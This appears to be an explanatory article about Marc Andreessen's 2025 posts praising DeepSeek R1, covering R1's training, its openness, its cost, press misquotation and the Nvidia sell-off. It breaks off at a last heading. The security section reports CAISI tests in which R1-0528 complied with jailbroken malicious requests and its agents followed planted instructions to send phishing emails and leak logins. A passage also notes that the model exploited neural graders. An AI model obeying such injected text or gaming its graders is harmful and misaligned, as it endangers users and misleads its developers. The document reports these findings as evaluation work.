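# Marc Andreessen's praise of DeepSeek R1 as "a profound gift to the world"

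## The post of 24 January 2025 and its background

On 24 January 2025 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the social network X to praise DeepSeek R1, an AI model that a Chinese company had released four days earlier. The full post reads "Deepseek R1 is one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen ...", followed by a robot emoji and a saluting face. NE Herald, a news site, embedded the post in full with its date. Moon of Alabama's *How The Chinese Beat Trump And OpenAI* (2025), a blog entry from the same day, gives the time as 9:19 UTC, the middle of the night in the United States.

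Andreessen made two claims in that sentence, one about how good R1 was and one about the terms on which DeepSeek released it. Much of the later confusion comes from people repeating only one of them.

### Andreessen, DeepSeek and R1

Andreessen became known in the 1990s for co-writing Mosaic, the first web browser to show images within a page, and co-founding Netscape, whose browser brought the web to a mass audience. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Peter Robinson, who interviewed him for the Hoover Institution in 2025, said the firm managed more than $40 billion. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook and publisher of the Llama AI models.

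He also had a political role. Fortune (2024) reported in December that he had spent about half his time since the presidential election at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida resort, helping with policy. Bloomberg Law's *Who's Who in Trump's New Silicon Valley Entourage* (2024) described him as advising Trump while keeping his day job. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, and Andreessen praised the model four days later.

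Andreessen's work at a16z gave him an interest in the matter. According to Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*, a news feature reposted on a blog, the firm had invested heavily in Databricks, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all prominent in open AI, and a former a16z partner, Sriram Krishnan, had become Trump's senior policy adviser on AI. It is hard to say whether those investments gave Andreessen more reason to welcome R1 or to worry about it. The firm stood to gain from a stronger public case for open models, but R1 was also a free competitor to Mistral and Meta.

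DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, China, that Liang Wenfeng founded in July 2023 and still runs. Its funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had co-founded years earlier and that trades using mathematical models. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek AI tops app charts in US, Europe* (2025), which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review, Liang's ultimate goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or beat people on a range of tasks. Liang also held a "substantial stockpile" of A100s, AI chips from the American company Nvidia that China could no longer buy. DeepSeek was already well funded and had produced several models when many Western readers first heard of it in January 2025.

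R1 is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous quantities of existing text. DeepSeek trained it as a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This makes it somewhat slower, as Radio Free Asia noted, but lets the user read how it arrived at the answer. The best-known reasoning model at the time was o1, from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. DeepSeek said R1 performed comparably. According to Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, R1's output cost $2.20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $60 for o1.

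A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers fixed in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model has "open weights" if its developer has published these numbers, so that anyone may download the model and run it. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which according to Fortune (2026) made it the largest open-weights model yet built when it appeared in July 2026. For a model to be open source in the strict sense, the developer must also publish enough of the code and enough information about the training data for others to study, change and rebuild it.

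People commonly call either one "open source", as Andreessen did. The journal Nature, in a passage that Moon of Alabama reproduced, instead called R1 "open-weight". It explained that DeepSeek had published R1 under an MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it freely, but that R1 was not fully open source because DeepSeek had not released the training data. A few days later Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, wrote in Fortune that R1 was "fully open-source", which is wrong on the stricter definition that Nature used.

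US export controls, which bar or limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, also help to explain why people used words like "breakthrough". Seddiq explained in *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* that the Biden administration issued the rules to limit China's access, and Hetzner reported that Nvidia could ship only a weakened version of its product there. A Chinese model nearly as good as the best American ones was therefore a surprise regardless of its price.

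### Other reactions that week

Talk of DeepSeek had already been building for days when Andreessen posted, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek's Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025). Some people at the World Economic Forum in Davos cited R1 as a reason for countries such as the US to redouble their efforts, and engineers on message boards were comparing its programming with that of the leading American models.

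The reaction closest to Andreessen's came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. LeCun wrote that DeepSeek showed "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", whose owners keep the weights private and sell access. Anyone who concluded that China was surpassing the US was "reading this wrong". He argued that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and free tools such as Meta's Llama models and its PyTorch library for building neural networks. DeepSeek had then added new ideas and published the result, so everyone else could benefit too.

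Sources differ slightly on the date of LeCun's text. Radio Free Asia dated the LinkedIn version to 25 January, and Yicai Global gave the same date for a version on X. But Kellogg (2025), in *what's this?*, was already discussing the text on the 24th, when it was five hours old. *Tech leaders respond to the rapid rise of DeepSeek*, Kowatek's repost of a news story written on the day of Andreessen's post, also quotes the LinkedIn version. LeCun and Andreessen therefore wrote at nearly the same time, and neither text refers to the other.

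LeCun's verb, "surpassing", was too strong, and "catching up with" would have fitted the evidence better. DeepSeek claimed only that R1 was comparable to o1, and Fox Business' *Silicon Valley praising Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* reported that experts thought the company's technology was still behind OpenAI's and Google's. LeCun was also crediting his own employer's tools. Even so, his argument makes the second half of Andreessen's sentence easier to understand, since both men thought R1 was valuable to outsiders because it had been published. LeCun saw openness as part of the reason DeepSeek had succeeded, whereas Andreessen treated it as the reason to be grateful.

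Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at Nvidia, also praised DeepSeek. Yicai Global quoted him as saying that it "spills all the training secrets", an overstatement given the missing data. Others saw it as a threat. On the same day as Andreessen's post, the American entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a "ccp state psyop", a psychological operation by the Chinese Communist Party, and accused it of faking low costs to make American AI unprofitable. Khosla's post, which Hetzner reproduced, offers no evidence. Fox Business reported that Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, called DeepSeek a wake-up call for America and asked for tighter export controls.

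A week after Andreessen's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on Reddit. Asked about publishing more of the company's research, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a different open source strategy. Fortune (2025) also reported his qualifications that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. The concession was still notable coming from a competitor, and it suggests that OpenAI had noticed the terms of R1's release as well as the model's performance.

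### How the quotation travelled

Some outlets quoted Andreessen's sentence in full, including Yicai Global, which did so on 27 January and dated the post correctly. But most readers probably saw only part of the sentence.

The Wall Street Journal (2025) ran its story under the headline "Silicon Valley Is Raving About a Made-in-China AI Model". According to The Wire China (2025), the line beneath it quoted the words "amazing and impressive". In the extract that investingLive published from the article, the quotation ends at "I've ever seen", before the phrase about a gift. Fox Business instead put "Profound gift to the world" in its headline. Its article quoted the whole text but split it into two sentences with the attribution between them, which makes "And as open source" read like an afterthought.

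Bloomberg's version differed most from the original. In *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership*, Vishnoi and Hsu (2025) quoted only "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs" and applied it to DeepSeek's app. TechCentral printed nearly the same sentence with "assistant" in place of "app". Andreessen had mentioned neither and had praised the R1 model, which anyone could download and run without the app.

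Other outlets made smaller changes to the post's wording. *DeepSeek's R1*, an agency report reprinted by the Indian newspaper The Tribune, dropped "and impressive" from the quotation in its headline and left out the "gift" phrase altogether. NE Herald changed "one of the most" to "the most" a few lines above the embedded post. *DeepSeek panic triggers tech stock sell-off as Chinese AI tops App Store*, a news story reposted by Kowatek, kept both the breakthrough and the "profound gift to the world" but cut the words linking them, "as open source".

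That last cut looks minor but distorts the meaning most, because a gift is something the receiver can keep. Most people who tried DeepSeek that week used the free app, which ran on the company's own machines and, under the privacy policy that Radio Free Asia examined, stored users' information on servers in China. DeepSeek could change the app, charge for it or switch it off, so it was a gift only in the sense that a free email account is one. But someone who has downloaded the weights under the MIT licence can run the model on their own computers, alter it and build products on it without asking DeepSeek, and the company has no practical way to take the copies back.

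The phrase "as open source" shows that Andreessen meant the open release of R1 was the gift. It also limits the compliment to what DeepSeek actually published. Without the phrase, he would appear to be thanking a Chinese company, or even China, for a good chatbot, which would have been a much odder thing for a Trump adviser to write.

A second kind of error concerns timing. On Sunday 26 January, Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in another post, referring to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Hetzner embedded that post with its date. Global Advisors' *DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment* dated it 27 January, the Monday on which technology shares fell, which makes it look like a response to the market. The Tribune quoted the Sputnik line first and the "breakthroughs" line several paragraphs later, without dating either. Fox Business called the Sputnik post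 "a comment" and placed it directly after an account of the first post. A reader of either article could easily suppose that Andreessen had praised DeepSeek and warned about it at the same time. The posts were two days apart, and the first contains nothing about rivalry between countries.

People may also confuse the post with *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), an essay by Alex Rampell, Andreessen's colleague at a16z. It appeared on the firm's website on 31 January, after first running in The Free Press, an American online publication. The essay never mentions Andreessen's post, and a notice on the site attributes such pieces to the individuals who write them and not to a16z. Rampell describes DeepSeek as a gift to the American people rather than to the world, and he means it in an "ironic sense", because in his view its success exposed the Biden administration's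 restrictive AI policy as a mistake. Andreessen's sentence is not ironic and does not mention American policy.

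## What DeepSeek gave away, and whether it was a breakthrough

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper DeepSeek published with the model, explains how the company trained R1. DeepSeek later revised the paper to add many details, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The training method is the strongest reason to call R1 a "breakthrough".

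### How R1-Zero learned to reason

The central experiment produced a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text from web pages and e-books. Developers normally train such a model next to imitate worked solutions that people have written or checked. DeepSeek skipped that step and used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the training software adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward.

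DeepSeek used simple rules to set the rewards. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model earned a further reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format, but nothing for reasoning in any particular way. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the grader, because a model trained for a long time tends to find answers that score well without being good. This limited the training to questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for instance, because it could not easily verify them.

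To turn rewards into adjustments, DeepSeek used an algorithm of its own called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each answer against the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Aᵢ is the answer's "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

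Suppose the model writes just four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would score only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a rare success on a hard question more strongly than a routine success on an easy one. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

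The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing time. It also limits the effect of any large change in an answer's probability and uses a small penalty to reduce the model's drift from a recent copy of itself.

DeepSeek ran this process for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. It measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high school students. R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The model's answers grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length, and it began to go back over its work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to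 seven times as frequent.

Reinforcement learning built this skill on abilities V3-Base already had. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and could already produce plausible solutions some of the time. GRPO depends on that, since it has nothing to reinforce until at least one answer in a group succeeds. Still, a fivefold rise in the score is striking, because the reinforcement learning gave the model no worked solutions to imitate.

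### What R1 added

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and it wrote poorly on anything outside its training subjects. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same base in four stages:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained on about 600,000 of these together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
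4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek used neural networks as graders only for the final 400 steps of the last training round, because the model began to exploit them.

All this work raised the AIME score by only about two points, to 79.8%. The large gains were in usability. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, the score rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. The table below compares both models with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, using scores from *DeepSeek-R1*.

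| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1's lead over o1 on AIME 2024 means very little, because the exam had 30 problems and each is worth more than three percentage points. DeepSeek also copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. o1 was clearly better at factual recall.

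Some outside evidence also came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. After the site adjusted for style, R1 tied for first with o1 and an experimental Google model. DeepSeek took its snapshot of the ranking on 24 January, the day of Andreessen's post. R1 had caught up with the best public models but had not overtaken them.

### The $5.6 million figure

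Much of the excitement that week, and the alarm among investors, concerned cost. Andreessen's post does not mention cost, but other people's praise often did, and the figure they repeated was for a different model. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and refers to V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

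2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

This figure is the notional cost of renting chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated plainly that it excludes earlier research and experiments. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, pointed out that it also excludes the cost of buying the chips, building a data centre and hiring staff, though he still thought the number was impressive.

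Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, also accepted the figure but objected to what people compared it with. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, which would put its total spending not far from that of the American laboratories. Amodei noted that nobody had confirmed that report.

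The cost of R1 itself became public only in September 2025, when the revised paper reported 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes clear that this is on top of the cost of V3. Together they come to about $5.87 million, so quoting $294,000 as the whole price of R1 leaves out about 95% of the total. Even that total excludes the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

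### An expected step or a surprise

In September 2024, when OpenAI first showed o1, Ball predicted that a Chinese laboratory would credibly replicate it within a few months. In *Novus Ordo Seclorum* (Ball, 2025), he called V3's efficiency "about on trend". He reasoned that the method behind o1 was a fairly simple algorithm, and that export controls on chips cannot stop good researchers from discovering one.

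Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. American models of V3's class were roughly a year old, and he thought V3 was about a factor of two weaker in computing terms, so a model that cost eight times less would have been normal progress. He found R1 less interesting than V3 because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. Reasoning training was so new that spending a little brought large gains, and several companies with a strong base model could have done the same.

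Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, and his essay drew objections. A reply on the AI platform Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, accused him of comparing V3 with a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the dates in his argument implied. It also argued that he should have drawn two cost curves, because the curve for open Chinese models had just caught up with the curve for closed American ones. The second objection is fair about what had changed, but it does not make V3's cost any less predictable.

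The argument that R1 was surprising depends on what people had believed beforehand. Ball himself wrote that many observers had thought OpenAI's method was years ahead of any foreign competitor, and that R1 was the first model to match o1 publicly, ahead of any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, few people in the West outside the AI profession had heard of DeepSeek six months earlier, and R1 led people to reassess their assumptions about global competition.

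Specialists could see R1 coming, and its abilities were not new, since OpenAI had shown a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. But OpenAI had not explained in technical detail how o1 worked. DeepSeek published its method, and R1-Zero, which Amodei's essay does not discuss, showed that a large model could learn to reason without examples to copy. "Breakthrough" seems fair for the R1-Zero result and its publication, but it is too strong for R1's performance or cost.

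### How open the release was

DeepSeek released the weights of both R1 and R1-Zero under the MIT licence, along with the paper. It also released six smaller models made by distillation, which here meant training existing open models on 800,000 examples from R1's development. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 670 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. The smallest distilled model has 1.5 billion, and Ball noted that some of the six would run on a good consumer laptop. Four of them started from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from Meta's Llama, so Meta's licence terms still apply to those two.

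DeepSeek did not release its training data or the full code it used to train the models. The strict sense of "open source" comes from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software and published one for AI in October 2024. The AI definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself.

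R1 meets the requirement on weights, and its licence is very permissive. It fails the requirement on training code and probably the one on data information, even after the revision. The paper now lists, for example, 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming questions, but it describes the 14.8 trillion tokens behind V3-Base in only a few sentences. By this standard, Andreessen should have called R1 "open weights" rather than "open source".

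Within days of the post, Hugging Face began Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. It planned to reproduce the distilled models first, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole training sequence from base model to finished reasoning model. By May 2025 it had completed the first step, with a public set of 350,000 reasoning examples and a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. R1 itself had generated the examples, so Open-R1 showed how much others could do with the published weights but did not reproduce R1 from scratch.

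The paper was nevertheless unusually informative for one from a leading AI company. In Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve the algorithms.

### Who has used Chinese open models

By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weights model there, Scientific American reported. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) cites a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face that the Financial Times had reported. The study found that new Chinese open models had taken 17% of downloads over the past year, against 15.8% for American ones, the first time China had led. Downloads are a rough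 measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of customers from one copy.

The most repeated statistic came from Andreessen's own firm, a16z. Martin Casado, a partner there, estimated to The Economist that 80% of the startups that pitched to the firm and built on open models used Chinese ones. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* applied the figure to AI startups in general, while ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* included the qualification about open models in a subheading. If a quarter of startups used open models, 80% of those would be only a fifth of all startups. The estimate is also one investor's impression of the companies that approached a16z, not the result of a survey.

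In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched a model called Composer 2 to more than a million daily users. Within hours a developer discovered that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology, Composer 2 came close to the best models at an eighth of the price. Sourcegraph, another American toolmaker, found that every competitive open coding model it tested traced back to a Chinese laboratory, according to a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026).

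These companies received something valuable, so "gift" has held up well in that sense. American businesses that compete with Chinese ones also benefited. But neither example shows anyone using R1 itself, and Chinese laboratories might have released strong open models without it. Another a16z partner, Anjney Midha, was less positive than Andreessen. Fortune (2025) quoted him in October as saying that open-source AI was "really China's game right now" and that this was not an encouraging picture.

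### Censorship and security

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later V3.1. It published the results in September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in Chinese. NIST reported that its censorship rate was similar to that of R1-0528, which NIST described as the most censored Chinese model in its evaluations.

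The security results were worse. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools, by planting malicious instructions where the agents would come across them. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details.

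CAISI was not entirely neutral. The announcement opens with the Secretary of Commerce declaring that American AI "dominates", and the comparison included GPT-5, which came out months after R1. But the gap on jailbreaks is too wide for either fact to explain. DeepSeek itself had rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and had warned that R1 could produce dangerous instructions after a jailbreak.

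The MIT licence makes these problems both better and worse. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to answer questions that DeepSeek taught it to avoid, or to remove whatever safeguards it has. A business that just downloads R1 and connects it to its email gets the model as it is, including its weakness to hijacking.

### DeepSeek in late 2026

DeepSeek has continued to publish its weights. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the American frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. V4 Pro equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition, at 96%, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. The tests DeepSeek chose had made the gap look like two months. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American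 model on five of seven tests, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

In September 2026, DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash and began sending V4 Pro requests to it until a larger V4.1-Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026). It has the same MIT licence as R1. Its output costs $0.60 per million tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak times, compared with $2.20 for R1 in January 2025. Early outside tests suggested that it was good value but not clearly ahead in ability (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). In October, DeepSeek released an update that it said completes tasks faster (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*).

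The US and Chinese governments have both begun to take an interest in such releases. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, described an October order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing advanced AI models abroad. Open-source technology would receive approval automatically, but Beijing could later use the rules to restrict what Chinese laboratories give away.

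## The "Sputnik moment" post and the fall in technology shares

Andreessen's second post reads "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." He published it on X on Sunday 26 January 2025, at 2.16pm in California according to The Guardian, which was 5.16pm in New York. The next day, Nvidia lost more market value than any company had before in a single day. News stories reported the two events together, which can give the impression that one caused the other.

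### The week before the sell-off

| January 2025 | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 20 | | DeepSeek releases R1 on a US public holiday, with stock markets shut |
| Friday 24 | 4.19am | Andreessen calls R1 "a profound gift to the world" |
| Saturday 25 to Sunday 26 | | DeepSeek's app overtakes ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store |
| Sunday 26 | 5.16pm | Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" |
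| Monday 27 | 9.30am to 4pm | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

American investors therefore had four trading days to react to R1, and they mostly didn't. Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, a newsletter written the day after the sell-off, recounts how people on X discussed nearly every aspect of R1 that week, including how much DeepSeek had really spent. On Wednesday the 22nd, Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcaster, asked on X whether R1 should change how anyone valued AI companies or the makers of their equipment. Nvidia's shares still finished the week higher. On Friday, hours after Andreessen's first post, Meta announced that it would raise its capital spending by about half, to as much as $65 billion. Investors were still rewarding companies for buying more chips, and The Edge Malaysia reported that Meta's shares rose to a record.

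The general public was also slow to pay attention. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a social network similar to X, treats 27 January as the peak of mainstream attention, a week after the release. The researchers chose that date from app rankings, press coverage and the market's reaction.

### How much Nvidia lost

Nvidia had its worst day since 16 March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq composite, which is dominated by technology companies, fell 3.1%. Broadcom, another American chip company, fell 17% and lost $200 billion. Oracle, which builds data centres, fell 14%. Electricity companies that expected to power those data centres fell even further. Goldman and Egan (2025), in *A shocking Chinese AI advancement called DeepSeek is sending US stocks plunging*, reported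 during the afternoon that Vistra was down 26% and Constellation Energy nearly 20%.

The rest of the market was fairly calm. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7%, and Milwaukee Independent noted that most US shares went up that day.

Nvidia's loss is simple to work out, since market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The shares closed at $142.62 on Friday, according to Athrappully (2025), in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*, and at $118.58 on Monday, according to NBC DFW. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly filing, gives 24.49 billion shares as of that November:

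($142.62 − $118.58) × 24.49 billion = $589 billion

Bloomberg printed this figure. Reuters and others printed $593 billion, which fits a Monday close of $118.42, 16 cents lower. Across all the company's shares, 16 cents comes to almost $4 billion. The higher close gives a fall of 16.9% and the lower one 17.0%, and both percentages appear in print. Probably some outlets used the price at the closing bell and others the official price that the exchange settled shortly afterwards. Athrappully printed a third closing price, $118.51, with a loss of $593.7 billion, but that price would give a loss of about $590 billion.

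All these totals are more than double the previous record, Nvidia's loss of about $279 billion in September 2024. Nvidia had become so large that a 9% fall was enough to set that record, and The Edge Malaysia reported that the company accounted for eight of the ten largest one-day losses of value in the S&P 500 index. The new record therefore partly reflects how much investors had bid up Nvidia's shares, which rose 239% in 2023 and another 171% in 2024.

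### Why investors sold, and the case against selling

Nvidia traded at 33 times its forecast annual earnings, so most of its value rested on profits that investors expected years later. Those profits depended on Meta, Microsoft and a few other customers buying ever more chips. DeepSeek said it had trained a comparable model, V3, on weaker chips for $5.6 million. If others could do the same, those customers might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told Vishnoi and Hsu that this could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain".

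The gains and losses fit that reasoning well. Companies that sold chips, servers or electricity fell hardest, while Meta, which buys chips and would save money if AI became cheaper, closed 1.9% higher. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found something similar among companies that use AI. The paper is an event study, which compares a share's actual return around news with its expected return. US firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure. The effect was stronger for firms short of money and for firms worried about data privacy, which had the most to gain from a free model they could run themselves.

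Analysts at the financial firm Cantor disagreed with the sellers. They wrote that day that advances like DeepSeek's would probably leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less", and recommended buying Nvidia. People often use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Suppose the computing needed for one answer falls to a tenth. Total demand for computing would halve if people asked for five times as many answers, but double if they asked for twenty times as many. The dispute was therefore about how strongly use would respond to a lower price. Nvidia pointed out that running a reasoning model takes a lot of chips after the training is over.

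Later figures support Cantor's view. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Some of that growth must reflect OpenRouter's increasing popularity, but Nvidia's revenue also rose, from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. These figures show that the feared collapse in demand did not happen, but they don't prove that cheaper models caused the growth, since companies might have spent as much without R1.

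### Whether the posts moved the market

The first post can hardly have caused the sell-off. After Andreessen praised R1, US shares traded for all of Friday and fell only slightly.

The second post is harder to rule out as a cause on timing alone. It appeared about 45 minutes before trading resumed in US index futures, contracts that let investors bet on the market while the exchanges are closed. By about midnight in New York, Nvidia was down more than 5% on an overnight trading system, and Nasdaq 100 futures were down nearly 2.5%. But at 1.20am, Vishnoi and Hsu attributed these falls to a weekend of talk about DeepSeek's low costs. They quoted Andreessen's Friday post and did not mention Sputnik. According to Surface Area, people on social media already widely expected on Sunday that Nvidia would suffer the next morning.

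Several other events may also help explain the fall. The app's rise to first place gave people who had never heard of R1 a reason to look it up. Early on Saturday, Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge fund analyst, had published a blog post of nearly 12,000 words arguing that Nvidia was overvalued. *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, a copy of a MarketWatch article on the SemiWiki forum, describes how the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared the post with more than four million followers between them. A thread that pointed to the post drew over 13 million views.

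Emanuel guessed that many Nvidia employees had read his essay and then sold shares they had held for years, because more people were reading it in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city. But web traffic from San Jose could come from anyone in Silicon Valley, and nobody has shown that Nvidia's staff sold unusually heavily that morning. Still, unlike Andreessen's six words, the essay gave investors a detailed argument for selling Nvidia.

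All of this information was already public. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, on 26 December. Michael Block, a market strategist at Third Seven Capital, told Goldman and Egan that markets had grown complacent and "may have been looking for an excuse to pull back". Share prices were high, and Microsoft and Apple were due to report earnings that week.

Event studies based on daily returns can estimate how shares moved around the release of R1, but they cannot separate the effect of Andreessen's post from that of Emanuel's essay or the app rankings. Everything that came out between Friday's close and Monday's opening affects the same Monday price. Taboga does not attribute the whole fall to DeepSeek, and describes the figures as "not estimates of causal effects" because the period overlapped with the earnings season.

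The post may have added a little to the alarm, as many others did that weekend, but there is no good evidence that it measurably moved prices. Its clearest effect was on how people described the event. Hetzner's article in Fortune used "Sputnik moment" in its headline half an hour before the market opened, when traders already expected Nvidia to start more than 10% down. *What is China's DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025) used the phrase that same morning to explain the app's popularity, and Insurance Journal (2026) quoted it a year later in an account of the crash.

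### Was it a Sputnik moment?

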